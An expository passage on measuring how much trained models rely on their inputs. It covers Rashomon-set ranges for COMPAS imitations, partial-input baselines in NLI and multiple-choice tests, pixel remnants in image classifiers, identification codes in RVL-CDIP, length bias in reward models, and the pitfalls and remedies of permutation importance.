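The framework can also help when the model of interest is secret. Fisher and colleagues applied it to 3,373 defendants from Broward County, all those in their data recorded as African-American or Caucasian. The outcome was the COMPAS violent score rather than reoffending, so a good model here is a good imitation of COMPAS. They used 500 defendants to train a reference model and set up the class, whose models predict a person's score from their similarity to each of those 500. The tolerance was 10% of the loss. They then measured reliance on the other 2,873 defendants for two groups of inputs:

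| Measure | Race and sex | Age, number of priors and felony charge |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm reliance | 0.94 | 1.87 |
| Model reliance of the reference model | 1.09 | 2.78 |
| Model class reliance | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.77 to 3.61 |
| 95% interval for the range | 1.00 to 1.73 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

The upper end of 1.56 means that scrambling race and sex together raises the loss of any good imitation in the class by at most 56%. The range shows that an imitation could be nearly as accurate as the reference model and still depend noticeably on race and sex. Someone who saw only the first two rows might have concluded that these inputs play no part, because the model retrained without them was slightly better on the held-out defendants, which put algorithm reliance below 1, and the reference model hardly used them.

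For age, priors and the felony charge, the lower end of 1.77 means that scrambling them raises the loss of every good imitation by at least 77%. The two ranges don't overlap, which supports the conclusion that race and sex matter less to the score than these three inputs do. However, the 95% intervals overlap slightly, between 1.62 and 1.73, which weakens the evidence for this ordering. No model in the class, good or bad, can rely on these three inputs more than the upper end of 3.61, but COMPAS might.

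These results describe imitations of COMPAS. Applying them to COMPAS itself requires assuming that the class contains at least one good imitation that relies on each group of inputs as much as COMPAS relies on that group or on unrecorded proxies for it. COMPAS doesn't have to be in the class. This assumption is weaker than the usual one, that the researcher knows what kind of formula the secret model uses, but it could still be false. For example, COMPAS might rely heavily on questionnaire answers about work that are correlated with race, while the imitations have access to race but not those answers. If race is only a rough substitute for the answers, an imitation that relied on race just as heavily would predict the score badly and fall outside the Rashomon set. COMPAS's reliance on the proxy could then be above 1.56 even though no good imitation relies that heavily on race.

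In the same paper, Fisher and colleagues simulated a case where such an assumption fails. They generated outcomes with an increasingly curved relationship to two inputs but considered only linear models, then checked how often the 95% intervals contained the true rule's reliance on each input. Under moderate curvature, intervals for model class reliance still had adequate coverage, while coverage from a standard method that refits a single model had begun to fall short. Under strong curvature both methods failed, mostly because the class no longer contained a good model with the right reliance. More data generally made the errors worse, since the intervals narrowed around the wrong values. The model class reliance intervals were more robust, but they were typically two to four times as wide as the standard ones.

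Because the COMPAS result groups age with criminal record, it does not show how much COMPAS relies on each. It is consistent with the strong dependence on age that Rudin and colleagues found when they reconstructed the scores. Fisher and colleagues also point out that a criminal record can be a proxy for race, because the police arrest some groups disproportionately often.

### From ranges to clouds

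A separate range for each input hides how the inputs trade off. In the coin example, the range is 1 to 2.5 for both copies of the reading. Taken together, the two ranges would seem to allow a good classifier that relies on neither copy, which is impossible. There are only four ways to use the two copies and still be right 80% of the time:

| Classifier | Reliance on X₁ | Reliance on X₂ |
|---|---|---|
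| Outputs X₁ | 2.5 | 1 |
| Outputs X₂ | 1 | 2.5 |
| "Heads" only if both readings are heads | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| "Heads" if either reading is heads | 1.75 | 1.75 |

In 2020 Jiayun Dong and Cynthia Rudin proposed plotting good models in this way, as points with one coordinate per input, and called the result a variable importance cloud. The cloud shows that a classifier which relies less on one copy has to rely more on the other. Scrambling both copies together also shows this, since the reliance is then 2.5 for all four classifiers. But with dozens of inputs, a cloud is hard to draw or read, and someone still has to find the models.

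Yilin Ning and colleagues introduced Shapley variable importance clouds in 2022. They use Shapley values to divide each good model's performance among the inputs, then pool the results across models into one average importance per input, with a measure of uncertainty. These averages are easier to report than a cloud, but they may not describe any single model. In the coin example, averaging over the first two classifiers would give each copy half the importance, although each classifier uses only one copy.

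The Rashomon set depends on the sample, and a few different cases can change which models qualify. To reduce this dependence, Jon Donnelly and colleagues published the Rashomon importance distribution in 2023. They resample the dataset many times, find the good models for each version, and record what share of those models give an input each level of importance. The result is more stable, but the shares count models, so they can change if the class includes many near-duplicates of one kind of model. A share of 90% also doesn't mean that a particular trained classifier has a 90% chance of relying on the input.

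### Inputs that nobody recorded

The methods described so far compare models that use the recorded inputs. But an input's importance can change when researchers add another input, and in practice some relevant inputs are always missing. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (Donnelly, Katta and colleagues, 2026) shows this with data on whether people repay a line of credit. When the only input was the percentage of a person's accounts with an unpaid balance, it was clearly important to every good model. After other inputs were added, its range of importance across good models included zero, while a risk score that banks buy from outside agencies remained important.

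Their method, UNIVERSE, extends the range to allow for missing inputs. Suppose the data lack income, which has two levels, high and low. The true rule for predicting repayment then splits into two rules, one for each income level, and both use only recorded inputs. If the analyst can state a maximum loss that each rule would have when applied to everyone, then both rules belong to the set of models with at most that loss. The importance of an input to the true rule lies between

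lowest importance in the set − τ − α and highest importance in the set + τ + α

Here importance is the difference e_switch − e_orig instead of the ratio, so zero means no reliance. α allows for sampling error, and τ allows for the possibility that an input matters more at one income level than at the other.

Donnelly and colleagues tested the intervals on four datasets, including the COMPAS data, after replacing the real labels with the outputs of known decision trees. The intervals contained the true importance more often than the 80% target. But the researchers supplied the correct values of the maximum loss and τ. In a real application, an analyst has to guess both, and a cautious guess can make the interval too wide to be useful.

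In the credit data, their best decision tree was 71% accurate. When they allowed rules with an accuracy as low as 68%, the range for the purchased risk score included zero, even with τ set to zero. They conclude that other, more interpretable inputs could easily replace the score, but the result shows only that they cannot rule out a replacement. They did not identify an input that could replace it. Still, many researchers would accept a 3-point drop in accuracy as parity, and allowing that drop was enough to show that an input that had seemed indispensable may not be.

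### Listing the good models

For small decision trees, researchers can list the Rashomon set instead of calculating limits. The main difficulty is the number of trees. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) notes that the set can contain more than 10¹² trees with only ten inputs and at most four questions in a row. The paper's program, SORTD, produces the trees in order of quality, so a user can stop after the best 100 or the best million. Each tree's score is its error rate plus a small penalty for each leaf (end point), and a lower score is better. Because this score is the sum of the scores of the tree's two branches, the program keeps a sorted list of good versions of each branch. It joins the two best versions first, then replaces one of them with the next on its list, choosing the replacement that raises the score less, and continues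 in this way. This made it up to 100 times faster than the previous best program, which finds all the trees within a tolerance but in no particular order.

Arslan and colleagues also tested how many trees they needed for a stable ranking of the inputs. Using 29 datasets, they compared rankings from the single best tree and from the best 100 with a ranking from the best 10,000. They counted the five most important inputs as matching if the overlap between the two lists was at least 0.8, where 1 means identical lists:

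| Comparison with the best 10,000 trees | Best tree only | Best 100 trees |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets where the top five inputs matched | 19 of 29 | 26 of 29 |
| Datasets where the full rankings were similar | 5 of 29 | 17 of 29 |

The best single tree was thus a poor guide to the full ranking in most datasets. However, this test measured importance with a kind of retraining ablation, by removing an input and checking how much worse the whole list of good trees became. The rankings therefore describe algorithm reliance rather than what a particular tree on the list uses. SORTD also requires yes-or-no inputs, and its search becomes impractical for deep trees.

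*From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (Liu and Lodi, 2026) does something similar for linear models that may use at most k inputs. There are about 75 million ways to choose 5 inputs out of 100, so the program avoids fitting most of them. It decides step by step which inputs to include or exclude, and calculates the lowest loss that any model consistent with those decisions could have. If that loss is too high, it discards all of those models at once. The program processes many of these groups in parallel on graphics chips, and ran 10 to 100 times faster than one that processed them one at a time. It can also collect all the sets of inputs that give near-optimal models.

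Such a list would be far more informative than a single reduced model that matches the full one. A researcher could see whether one set of five inputs comes close to the best loss or thousands do, and whether some input appears in every set. If one does, every good linear model with five inputs must use it. A model with all 100 inputs might still give it little weight, because the 95 inputs left out of the smaller model could replace it.

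## Do text and image classifiers use only the part that suffices?

In language and image tasks, a model can classify many examples correctly from only part of each one, such as one of two sentences, a few dozen pixels, or the answer options without the question. Researchers call a model given only that part a partial-input baseline. They mostly use these baselines to check datasets, because a task that requires both parts should not be solvable from one. Many have also concluded from an accurate baseline that models given the whole example rely on the same part, which is the step from claim (a) to claim (c).

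### A hypothesis without its premise

In natural language inference, a model is given a premise, such as "Two dogs are running through a field", and has to decide whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, must be true (entailment), must be false (contradiction) or could be either (neutral). This premise entails that there are animals outdoors, contradicts the claim that the pets are sitting on a couch, and leaves open whether some puppies are running to catch a stick. The best-known dataset, SNLI (Stanford Natural Language Inference), contains about 570,000 such pairs. Its creators took the premises from photo captions and paid online workers to write a hypothesis of each kind for each one.

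The label depends on the premise, so it should be hard to predict from the hypothesis alone. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a neural network on only the hypotheses and tested it on ten datasets. On six of them it did significantly better than always guessing the most common label. On SNLI it was right 69% of the time, compared with 34% for guessing and 89% for the best model then available that also used the premise. On one of the other datasets it beat the best published model that used both, by 87% to 81%.

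In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) reached 67% accuracy on SNLI with a simpler classifier that considers only which words and word pairs occur. They traced the giveaways to the workers' habits. To contradict a caption, workers often used words like "nobody" or "never", or wrote about a cat, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. For entailment, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". For neutral hypotheses, they added a reason or purpose, which made these sentences longer. The example with the two dogs comes from the instructions given to the workers and contains several of these patterns.

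Gururangan and colleagues then tested whether full models exploit the same giveaways. They called a test item easy if their hypothesis-only classifier got it right and hard otherwise. Three strong full models scored 92% to 93% on the easy items but 69% to 73% on the hard ones. They conclude that such models "rely heavily on annotation artifacts", meaning the giveaways.

The gap is consistent with some reliance on giveaways, but the hard items could also be harder for other reasons, such as unusual wording or doubtful labels. The hard items are the ones the hypothesis-only classifier got wrong, so a model that only copied that classifier would have scored 0% on them. The actual score of about 70% is therefore evidence against the conclusion. Much stronger later networks still got only about 70% of the whole test set right from the hypothesis alone, so much of the full models' success must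 have come from the premise.

### Editing the premise

A more direct test is to change the premise and see whether a trained model changes its answer. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, did this with RoBERTa, a language model that they trained for the task in two versions, one with the hypothesis alone and one with both sentences. They also used a second dataset, δ-SNLI, which asks whether an additional sentence makes an open hypothesis more or less likely. For example, if a man is sitting in a dim restaurant, learning that he is browsing a menu makes it less likely that he is eating. Here the partial version received only the additional sentence. The accuracies were:

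| Dataset | Possible answers | Part of the input | All of the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 3 | 70% | 91% |
| δ-SNLI | 2 | 65% | 82% |

The full models were therefore 21 and 17 points more accurate overall, which is hard to explain unless they used the rest of the input (the context) on at least some items. But on most items the part was enough to get the right answer, and a full model could have ignored the context on those items without losing accuracy.

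Srikanth and Rudinger selected test items that the partial version of RoBERTa or a bag-of-words model got right. The bag-of-words model received the whole input but considered only which words and short phrases occurred in it. They then rewrote the context so that the right answer changed, and left the hypothesis or additional sentence as it was. In one item, the premise described a little girl walking an ox in a green field, which contradicted the hypothesis that she was riding her ox in a desert. In the edited premise, the ox carried her through the Sahara, so the answer became entailment. One of the two researchers edited 300 items from each dataset, and the other labelled the results without knowing the intended answers. Their agreement was substantial but not perfect, so even a very good model might not reach 100% accuracy.

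A model that ignored the context would give the same answer before and after an edit, so it could not be right both times. Without any further training, the full version of RoBERTa achieved these accuracies on the edited SNLI items, with 50 items for each change:

| Original answer | Changed to entailment | Changed to neutral | Changed to contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
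| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

On δ-SNLI it scored 75% in one direction and 76% in the other. The bag-of-words model scored 16% on the edited SNLI items and 24% on those from δ-SNLI, far below the 33% and 50% expected from guessing. This suggests that the edits did not introduce new giveaway words. However, its low scores partly reflect how the items were selected, because the researchers deliberately included items that it got right before the edit.

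The exception is the change from neutral to entailment, where RoBERTa scored 42%. With 50 items, the 95% interval extends about 14 points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference from the other changes. Workers may have added extra details to neutral hypotheses, and those details may have kept pushing the model towards "neutral" even after the edited premise confirmed them.

The edits show that RoBERTa used the context on most items for which part of the input had been enough, but not that it ignored the giveaways. It got about a quarter of the edited items wrong, and on some of them it remained highly confident in the old answer, so the "don't" in the title is a little too strong. Srikanth and Rudinger are more cautious in their conclusion, where they call a strong partial-input baseline a warning that a full model might be ignoring the context, but not proof that it is.

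They also report that the full models were usually more confident in the right answer than the partial ones. This is weaker evidence, because it compares two separately trained models.

### When the part fails

A weak partial-input baseline doesn't prove that a dataset has no giveaways, or that models which do well on it are solving the task as intended. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) constructed two datasets to show this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*.

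For the first, they made three copies of every SNLI item, gave each copy a different label, and replaced its premise with the name of that label. Each hypothesis appears equally often with all three labels, so a hypothesis-only model can do no better than chance. A model that also sees the premise can label every item correctly by copying it.

A premise-only baseline would expose this trick, so in the second dataset they split the giveaway between the two sentences. They added one code word to the premise and another to the hypothesis, and the combination determines the label:

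| Code word in the premise | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and column contains each label once, so neither code word alone helps predict the label, as with the two coin tosses in the exclusive-or example. A full model could memorise the nine combinations and score 100% without using the meaning of either sentence.

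Feng and colleagues also found a milder case in SNLI itself. BERT, another language model, was 70.1% accurate with the hypothesis alone and 88.3% accurate with both sentences. When they trained it on the hypothesis plus the last noun of the premise, it reached 74.6%. The 4.5-point gain equals 15% of the items the hypothesis-only version had missed. In one of these, the hypothesis was that a young boy is crying, and the added noun was "camera". BERT correctly chose contradiction, apparently because similar training captions described children smiling at the camera.

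Feng and colleagues regard this as a giveaway because the noun looks useless to a person. That is debatable, since people do tend to smile for photographs, so some of the gain may reflect ordinary background knowledge. But the constructed datasets are enough to prove the general point, which also matters in practice. SWAG's developers built a dataset about how everyday situations continue and chose wrong answers that fooled a set of partial-input and other simple classifiers, yet BERT still solved it easily when given the full input.

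### Five percent of the pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found that image classifiers can classify images correctly from very few of their pixels. They trained several networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. For each photograph, they searched for the pixels that best supported a network's answer. They repeatedly masked the pixel whose removal least reduced the network's confidence in that answer, until only 5% of the pixels remained, about 51 of 1,024.

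ResNet18, one of the networks, was 95.2% accurate on whole photographs and 94.8% accurate on these remnants, without any retraining. People classified similar remnants correctly only 19% of the time. Carter and colleagues then trained new ResNet18 networks on the remnants alone, which reached 95.0% accuracy. New networks trained on a random 5% of pixels instead reached only 51%.

This looks like an extreme case of accuracy parity, but the reduced models had help. A network with access to the whole photograph had chosen the pixels, and it had made a different choice for each photograph. The choice itself can therefore carry information about that network's answer. Carter and colleagues based the selection on the network's answer rather than the true label, which kept the true label from leaking into the remnants, but the network's own answer could still leak. Their results with different combinations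 of networks suggest that it did:

| Network trained on the remnants | Pixels chosen by ResNet20 | Pixels chosen by ResNet18 | Pixels chosen by VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 94.9% | 92.1% |
| ResNet18 | 92.5% | 95.0% | 92.6% |
| VGG16 | 92.5% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| *Accuracy of the choosing network on whole photographs* | *92.5%* | *95.2%* | *93.7%* |

Accuracy depends almost entirely on which network chose the pixels, rather than which network learned from them. ResNet20 was more accurate with the 5% of pixels chosen by ResNet18 than with whole photographs (94.9% compared with 92.5%). Carter and colleagues interpret the table as evidence that the chosen pixels contain real patterns that any of these networks can learn. That may be true, but the networks could also be learning to infer the choosing network's answer from its choice of pixels. In that case, the 95% accuracy would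 not show that 5% of a photograph is enough to classify it without access to the rest.

The test without retraining is better evidence about the original network because it involves only one model. It shows that the network can reach its answer from the remaining pixels, but not that it needs them, because a photograph may contain several separate sets of pixels that are each sufficient. The full search procedure is designed to find all of these sets.

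One ResNet18 network classified a set of remnants with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18, trained on the same photographs from a different random starting point, classified only 26% of the same remnants correctly. ResNet20 and VGG16 did little better. The networks thus responded to different pixels, even though they were nearly equally accurate on whole photographs.

Second, networks trained on remnants did badly on whole photographs, with an accuracy of about 21% for the two ResNets and 42% for VGG16. Carter and colleagues point out that whole photographs are very unlike what these networks had seen in training. They also warn that a model trained on remnants may rely on different features from the original model, because its training data were so different.

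On ImageNet, which has larger photographs, a new Inception v3 network trained on the 10% of pixels kept from each photograph was 71.4% accurate, about 6 points below the standard version with whole photographs. The pixels that sufficed for the standard network were often near the edges of the picture. In a photograph of a pizza, they mostly showed the plate and the table.

### Codes stamped on documents

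In the star catalogue, retraining without redshift made redshift look much less important than it was to the trained classifier. The same thing happens with scanned documents. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) audits a collection of 400,000 pages that researchers use to test how well classifiers sort documents into 16 categories, such as letters, invoices and résumés. All the pages come from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, and the parties that handed them over stamped identification codes on them.

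The codes are good predictors of a page's document type, even though they have nothing to do with it. Pages with neighbouring numbers tend to belong to the same category, possibly because the companies kept similar documents in the same files. Nearly all codes on handwritten pages begin with a 5. Larson and Leach trained a classifier on the codes alone, using features such as position, format and number. It was right 69% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing.

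Someone could conclude that classifiers with an accuracy of 90% or more owe most of it to the codes. Larson and Leach tested this in two ways. They erased the codes from the test pages and ran the trained classifiers again, and they also trained new classifiers on pages without codes:

| Classifier | Codes present | Codes erased, same model | Retrained and tested without codes |
|---|---|---|---|
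| AlexNet (image) | 89.3% | 84.9% | 88.5% |
| DiT (image) | 92.8% | 89.4% | 92.2% |
| BERT (text) | 92.3% | 90.9% | 91.4% |
| LayoutLMv3 (text, layout and image) | 94.8% | 92.7% | 94.4% |
| DocXClassifier (image) | 94.0% | 93.2% | – |
| Donut (image) | 95.2% | 84.2% | – |

The seven image classifiers that the researchers trained themselves lost 3.1 to 4.8 points when the codes were removed from only the test pages, but 0.5 to 1.0 points when the codes were also removed from the training pages. Testing only the retrained classifiers would therefore have understated how much the original ones relied on the codes. The 69% achieved with the codes alone would have overstated it, since most of the classifiers lost only a few points without codes.

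The last two rows show classifiers that other teams had trained on the same collection. Their accuracies differ by only about 1 point, but without the codes, DocXClassifier lost less than 1 point and Donut lost 11.

Erasing part of a page could make it harder for any model to classify. To check this, Larson and Leach tested four general-purpose image models that had not been trained on this collection. These models were 0.3 to 1.8 points more accurate without the codes, so the trained classifiers lost accuracy mostly because of what they had learned from the codes.

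The audit also found that erasing the codes lowered the image classifiers' accuracy by 12 to 18 points on 3,553 test pages to which the auditors could not assign one clear category, compared with 2 to 4 points on the other pages. The content of the doubtful pages often doesn't support the label in the dataset, but the code indicates where in the archive a page came from, which helps a classifier reproduce the label anyway.

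### Answering without the question

Language models can often answer multiple-choice questions from the options alone. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (2019) describes Aristo, a system for answering school science questions. Its developers trained a new version on the options alone, which scored 38%. When they instead withheld the questions from the existing version, it scored 35%. The two procedures gave similar results here, but neither shows what a model does when it also has the question.

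With later language models, researchers could skip the retraining and leave the question out of the prompt. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four models only the answer options from three well-known tests, along with a few solved examples in the same format. In 11 of 12 cases, the models significantly beat the baseline of always choosing the most common answer letter, by up to 33 points. To check whether the models had memorised the tests, the researchers also gave them the questions with the options blank or missing. A model that had memorised the answer letters should still have done well, but the scores were rarely above the baseline.

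*Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (Balepur and Rudinger, 2024) tests whether models ignore the question when they have it. Balepur and Rudinger built a set of 820 questions in pairs that share the same two options but have different right answers. A model that used only the options would choose the same one both times and get half of the questions right. They compared how 12 models ranked on these questions and on the original ones. The rankings were very similar, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of about 0.9, where 1 means identical rankings.

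They conclude that the models did not owe their high ranks to the options alone. The unchanged ranking supports this, because a model that depended on the options much more than the others would have dropped. But the ranking would also stay the same if all the models depended on the options to a similar degree. A better measure of how much each model uses the question is how far its accuracy on the paired questions exceeds 50%.

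Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, repeated the options-only test with 12 newer models, some of which write out their reasoning before they answer. All of them did well above chance. GPT-5, for example, got 56% of a set of school science questions right from the options alone. The models came closest to matching their full-question accuracy on a set of graduate-level questions, where a few scored about as well without the question as with it when they answered immediately. When they reasoned first, they did clearly better with the full question.

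The written reasoning also suggested that models sometimes succeed without the question by using a superficial cue. One question was which object would best demonstrate a reaction that releases heat. Given only the options (car engine, refrigerator, frying pan and glass bottle), Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine because it was the only one that doesn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the model incorrectly chose the glass bottle.

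More often, the models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false statements or tried to guess the missing question. When they guessed a question and then answered correctly, the guess matched the real question in meaning 83% of the time on the school science questions, compared with 9% when they answered wrongly. The written reasoning passed three consistency checks but may not be what produced the answers, and the researchers could not rule out that some questions had been in the training data. Still, the result weakens the assumption that success with part of the input must come from a superficial shortcut, since a capable model may be able to work out from the options what the question probably was.

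### Reward models and answer length

Developers of chatbots often train them with a reward model, which learns from pairs of answers to predict which one people prefer. They then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Longer answers tend to get higher scores, so Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, tested whether length alone could replace the reward model. They trained a language model on three kinds of task, once with a normal reward model and once with a formula that only rewarded answers for being close to a target length. An automatic judge, designed to imitate human preferences, then compared the answers with those of the same model before this training:

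| Task | Preferred over the starting model, normal reward | Preferred over the starting model, length only | Average length, normal reward | Average length, length only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 58% | 56% | 230 | 118 |
| Technical questions | 58% | 59% | 257 | 252 |
| Conversation | 63% | 64% | 94 | 98 |

(The lengths are in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The starting model's answers to general questions averaged 100.)

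Chatbots trained with the formula matched those trained with the reward model on all three tasks. This doesn't establish that length predicts human preferences as accurately as the reward model does, let alone that the reward model uses only length. On general questions, the two chatbots were almost equally successful with answers of very different lengths. Length also can't fully explain the results there, because choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave an average of 141 tokens and a score of only 48%. The length-only training must have changed something else about the answers.

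Singhal and colleagues have better evidence about the reward models themselves. When they compared answers of similar length, only 2% of the improvement in reward remained on general questions and 27% on conversation. On technical questions 53% remained, although those answers were already close to the maximum length.

Even this comparison leaves open whether the reward model responds to length or to something that comes with it, such as more detail. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) have a language model rewrite each answer in a way that tries to change only one property. The rewriter also makes unwanted changes, such as correcting typing errors, so they have it reverse the change in a second rewrite and compare the two rewrites, which should both contain the same corrections. The method assumes that the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and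 that their effect on the score adds to the effect of the property. On leading reward models, its results differed substantially from a simple comparison of average scores with and without the property.

In newer reward models, scores still tend to rise with answer length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations between length and score of 0.37 and 0.27 for two of them on a standard test, where 0 means no relationship. The models could be rewarding length itself, or they could be rewarding thorough answers that happen to be long.

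## What does scrambling an input of the trained classifier show?

Retraining produces a second classifier. Scrambling keeps the original one and changes the cases it receives. Leo Breiman introduced this method, now called permutation importance, in 2001. It has four steps:

1. Run the trained model on labelled cases, preferably ones held out of training, and record its average loss.
2. Shuffle one input, so that each case gets the value of another case chosen at random. Leave the labels and all other inputs as they are.
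3. Run the same model on the altered cases and record the loss again.
4. Subtract the first loss from the second. Repeat with new shuffles and average the results to reduce the influence of chance.

Breiman designed the method for random forests. A random forest trains many decision trees, each on a random sample of the cases, and averages their predictions or takes a vote. He tested each tree on the cases outside its sample. Fisher and colleagues test the model as a whole when they shuffle an input, so their method works for any kind of model. Their measure, called model reliance, is the ratio of the two losses rather than the difference.

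If the trained model's outputs never depend on an input, that input's score is exactly zero, however well it predicts the label. Retraining without the input doesn't guarantee a score of zero, because the new model may use the remaining inputs differently.

But a score of zero does not prove that the classifier ignores the input. Suppose the label is a fair coin toss and the classifier always outputs the result of a second, unrelated toss. Shuffling the second toss changes about half of the outputs, but the classifier is right half the time before and after. Comparing the new outputs with the old ones, instead of with the labels, would reveal the dependence. *LUCID* (2026), a paper on measuring importance for individual cases, defines permutation importance by comparing new outputs with old ones.

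### Cases that never occur

Shuffling an input breaks its connections with both the label and the other inputs. If a model uses sex and pregnancy, shuffling pregnancy creates pregnant men, as Hooker and Mentch point out in *Please Stop Permuting Features*. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, give other examples of impossible combinations, such as retired children and people who finished school before they were born. In the telescope data, where density depends on width, shuffling the width alone leaves most images with a density that contradicts their other measurements. Pagliaro and La Barbera warn that this can make the scores misleading.

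Shuffling often produces unrealistic cases even when no formula connects the inputs. Take two normally distributed inputs with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. They differ by more than 1.34 in about 0.3% of real cases, but in 34% of cases after shuffling. The training data contain almost no cases like these, so the model's outputs for them depend on how that type of model extrapolates.

### Two overrated inputs

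Hooker and Mentch measured the effect with simulated data for which they knew the right answer. The outcome is a number instead of a class, and it depends on ten inputs:

Y = X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄ + X₅ + 0 × X₆ + 0.5 × X₇ + 0.8 × X₈ + 1.2 × X₉ + 1.5 × X₁₀ + noise

Each input is spread evenly between 0 and 1. In one version all ten are independent, and in the other X₁ and X₂ have a correlation of about 0.9. Hooker and Mentch generated 2,000 cases, trained a linear model, a random forest and a small neural network, and ranked the inputs by permutation importance. They repeated this 50 times and averaged the ranks.

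When the inputs were independent, scrambling ranked them correctly for all three kinds of model, with X₁ to X₅ tied. When X₁ and X₂ were correlated, scrambling the inputs of the random forests and neural networks ranked those two above X₃, X₄ and X₅, although all five have the same weight, and often above X₉, which has a larger weight. The ranking was still correct for the linear models, because a linear model follows the same formula outside the data as inside it.

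More data reduced the overrating but did not always remove it. In another version, Hooker and Mentch lowered the weights of X₁ and X₂ to 0.8, so that both should have ranked below X₃, X₄ and X₅, and varied the number of cases from 100 to 5,000. The overrating disappeared with enough data when the correlation was weak. When it was strong, X₁ and X₂ still ranked too high at 5,000 cases.

This can distort the choice of inputs for a reduced model. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019), an extended version of the same work, describes a researcher who repeatedly discards the lowest-ranked input and retrains. The researcher could discard inputs that would have predicted better and keep a group of correlated inputs that each add little.

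### Why random forests overrate correlated inputs

Hooker and Mentch explain the effect with a smaller example. The outcome is X₁ plus a little noise, and X₂ has no influence on it, but the two inputs have a correlation of 0.9. A decision tree repeatedly splits the training cases in two by whether an input is above or below some value. Each final group is a leaf, and the tree predicts the average outcome of the training cases in that leaf. Because X₁ and X₂ are strongly correlated, a split on X₂ separates high outcomes from low ones almost as well as a split on X₁, so trees use both.

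In nearly all training cases, the two inputs are both low, both middling or both high. Suppose a case has a value of 0.1 on both inputs, and shuffling changes X₂ to 0.9. No training case is close to this combination, so each tree must put it in a leaf with training cases that are further away. In some trees, both inputs are low in those cases, and the tree predicts about 0.1. In others, both are high, and the tree predicts about 0.9. If the trees are split evenly, the forest predicts about 0.5. The true outcome is still about 0.1, so the error rises by about 0.4 and X₂ looks important.

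Neural networks have no leaves, and their errors have a different source. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks on data of this kind and found that the networks' predictions differed from each other much more in regions without training cases. These differences also increase the loss after shuffling.

The outcome does not depend on X₂, so the forest's score for X₂ is wrong as a measure of that dependence. The score is partly right about the forest, because the trees split on X₂ and changing it changes the output. But much of the score comes from cases the forest would never receive in normal use.

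Ewald and colleagues give a more extreme example with simulated data, in which X₂ was almost a copy of X₁ and neither was related to the outcome. A linear model trained on these data still included the term 0.36 × X₁ − 0.36 × X₂. The two parts nearly cancel on the unshuffled data, but shuffling either input breaks the cancellation, so both inputs appeared important.

They also give an exact version, in which X₂ is a perfect copy of X₁ and the model is X₁ − X₂. This model outputs 0 for every real case. Its average squared error is 1, and shuffling X₁ raises it to 3, so the model relies on X₁. Yet on real cases its outputs are identical to those of a model that ignores all its inputs and always outputs 0. Its reliance on X₁ has practical consequences only if the two inputs can differ, for example through a recording error.

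### Making the altered cases realistic

One remedy is to shuffle an input only among cases that are alike on the other inputs. Fisher and colleagues call this measure conditional model reliance. Their example is a model that predicts promotions from age and wealth, which tend to rise together. Swapping wealth only between people of the same age preserves that relationship. The loss then rises only if the model uses something about wealth that cannot be predicted from age.

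Exact matches are rare when there are many inputs or the inputs are continuous. Fisher and colleagues propose two alternatives. One uses every exchange but gives more weight to those that produce likely combinations, and none to those that produce impossible ones. The other exchanges residuals, the differences between an input's actual values and the values predicted from the other inputs. Suppose a model predicts the number of rooms in a house from its floor area. A small house has 5 rooms where the model predicts 4, and a large one has 6 where it predicts 7. Exchanging the residuals of +1 and −1 gives the small house 3 rooms and the large one 8, which are both plausible.

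This requires an additional model for each input. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) argues that the additional model can often be simple, because inputs tend to have simpler relationships with each other than with the label. Exchanging residuals also assumes that their spread is the same whatever the values of the other inputs. If large houses vary more in their number of rooms than small ones, a small house could receive a residual of −5 from a large one and end up with a negative number of rooms.

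Knockoffs are artificial substitutes for the inputs. A program generates them without using the labels, so that swapping any input with its knockoff leaves the statistical relationships among all the inputs and knockoffs unchanged. Statisticians developed them to select inputs while limiting the share of false discoveries. To measure an input's importance, a researcher can replace it with its knockoff and record how much the trained model's loss rises. As with conditional shuffling, the result depends on how well the program models the relationships between the inputs.

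Local-effect methods avoid large changes, so the altered cases stay close to real ones. They divide an input's range into short intervals, move each case from one end of its interval to the other, and record how much the output changes. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, add up these output changes along paths through the data and use the variance of the totals as the input's importance. An input absent from the model gets a score of zero, and an input in a linear model gets its squared weight times its variance, regardless of its correlations with other inputs. The method is less useful for yes-or-no inputs, where the smallest possible step is the full change from yes to no.

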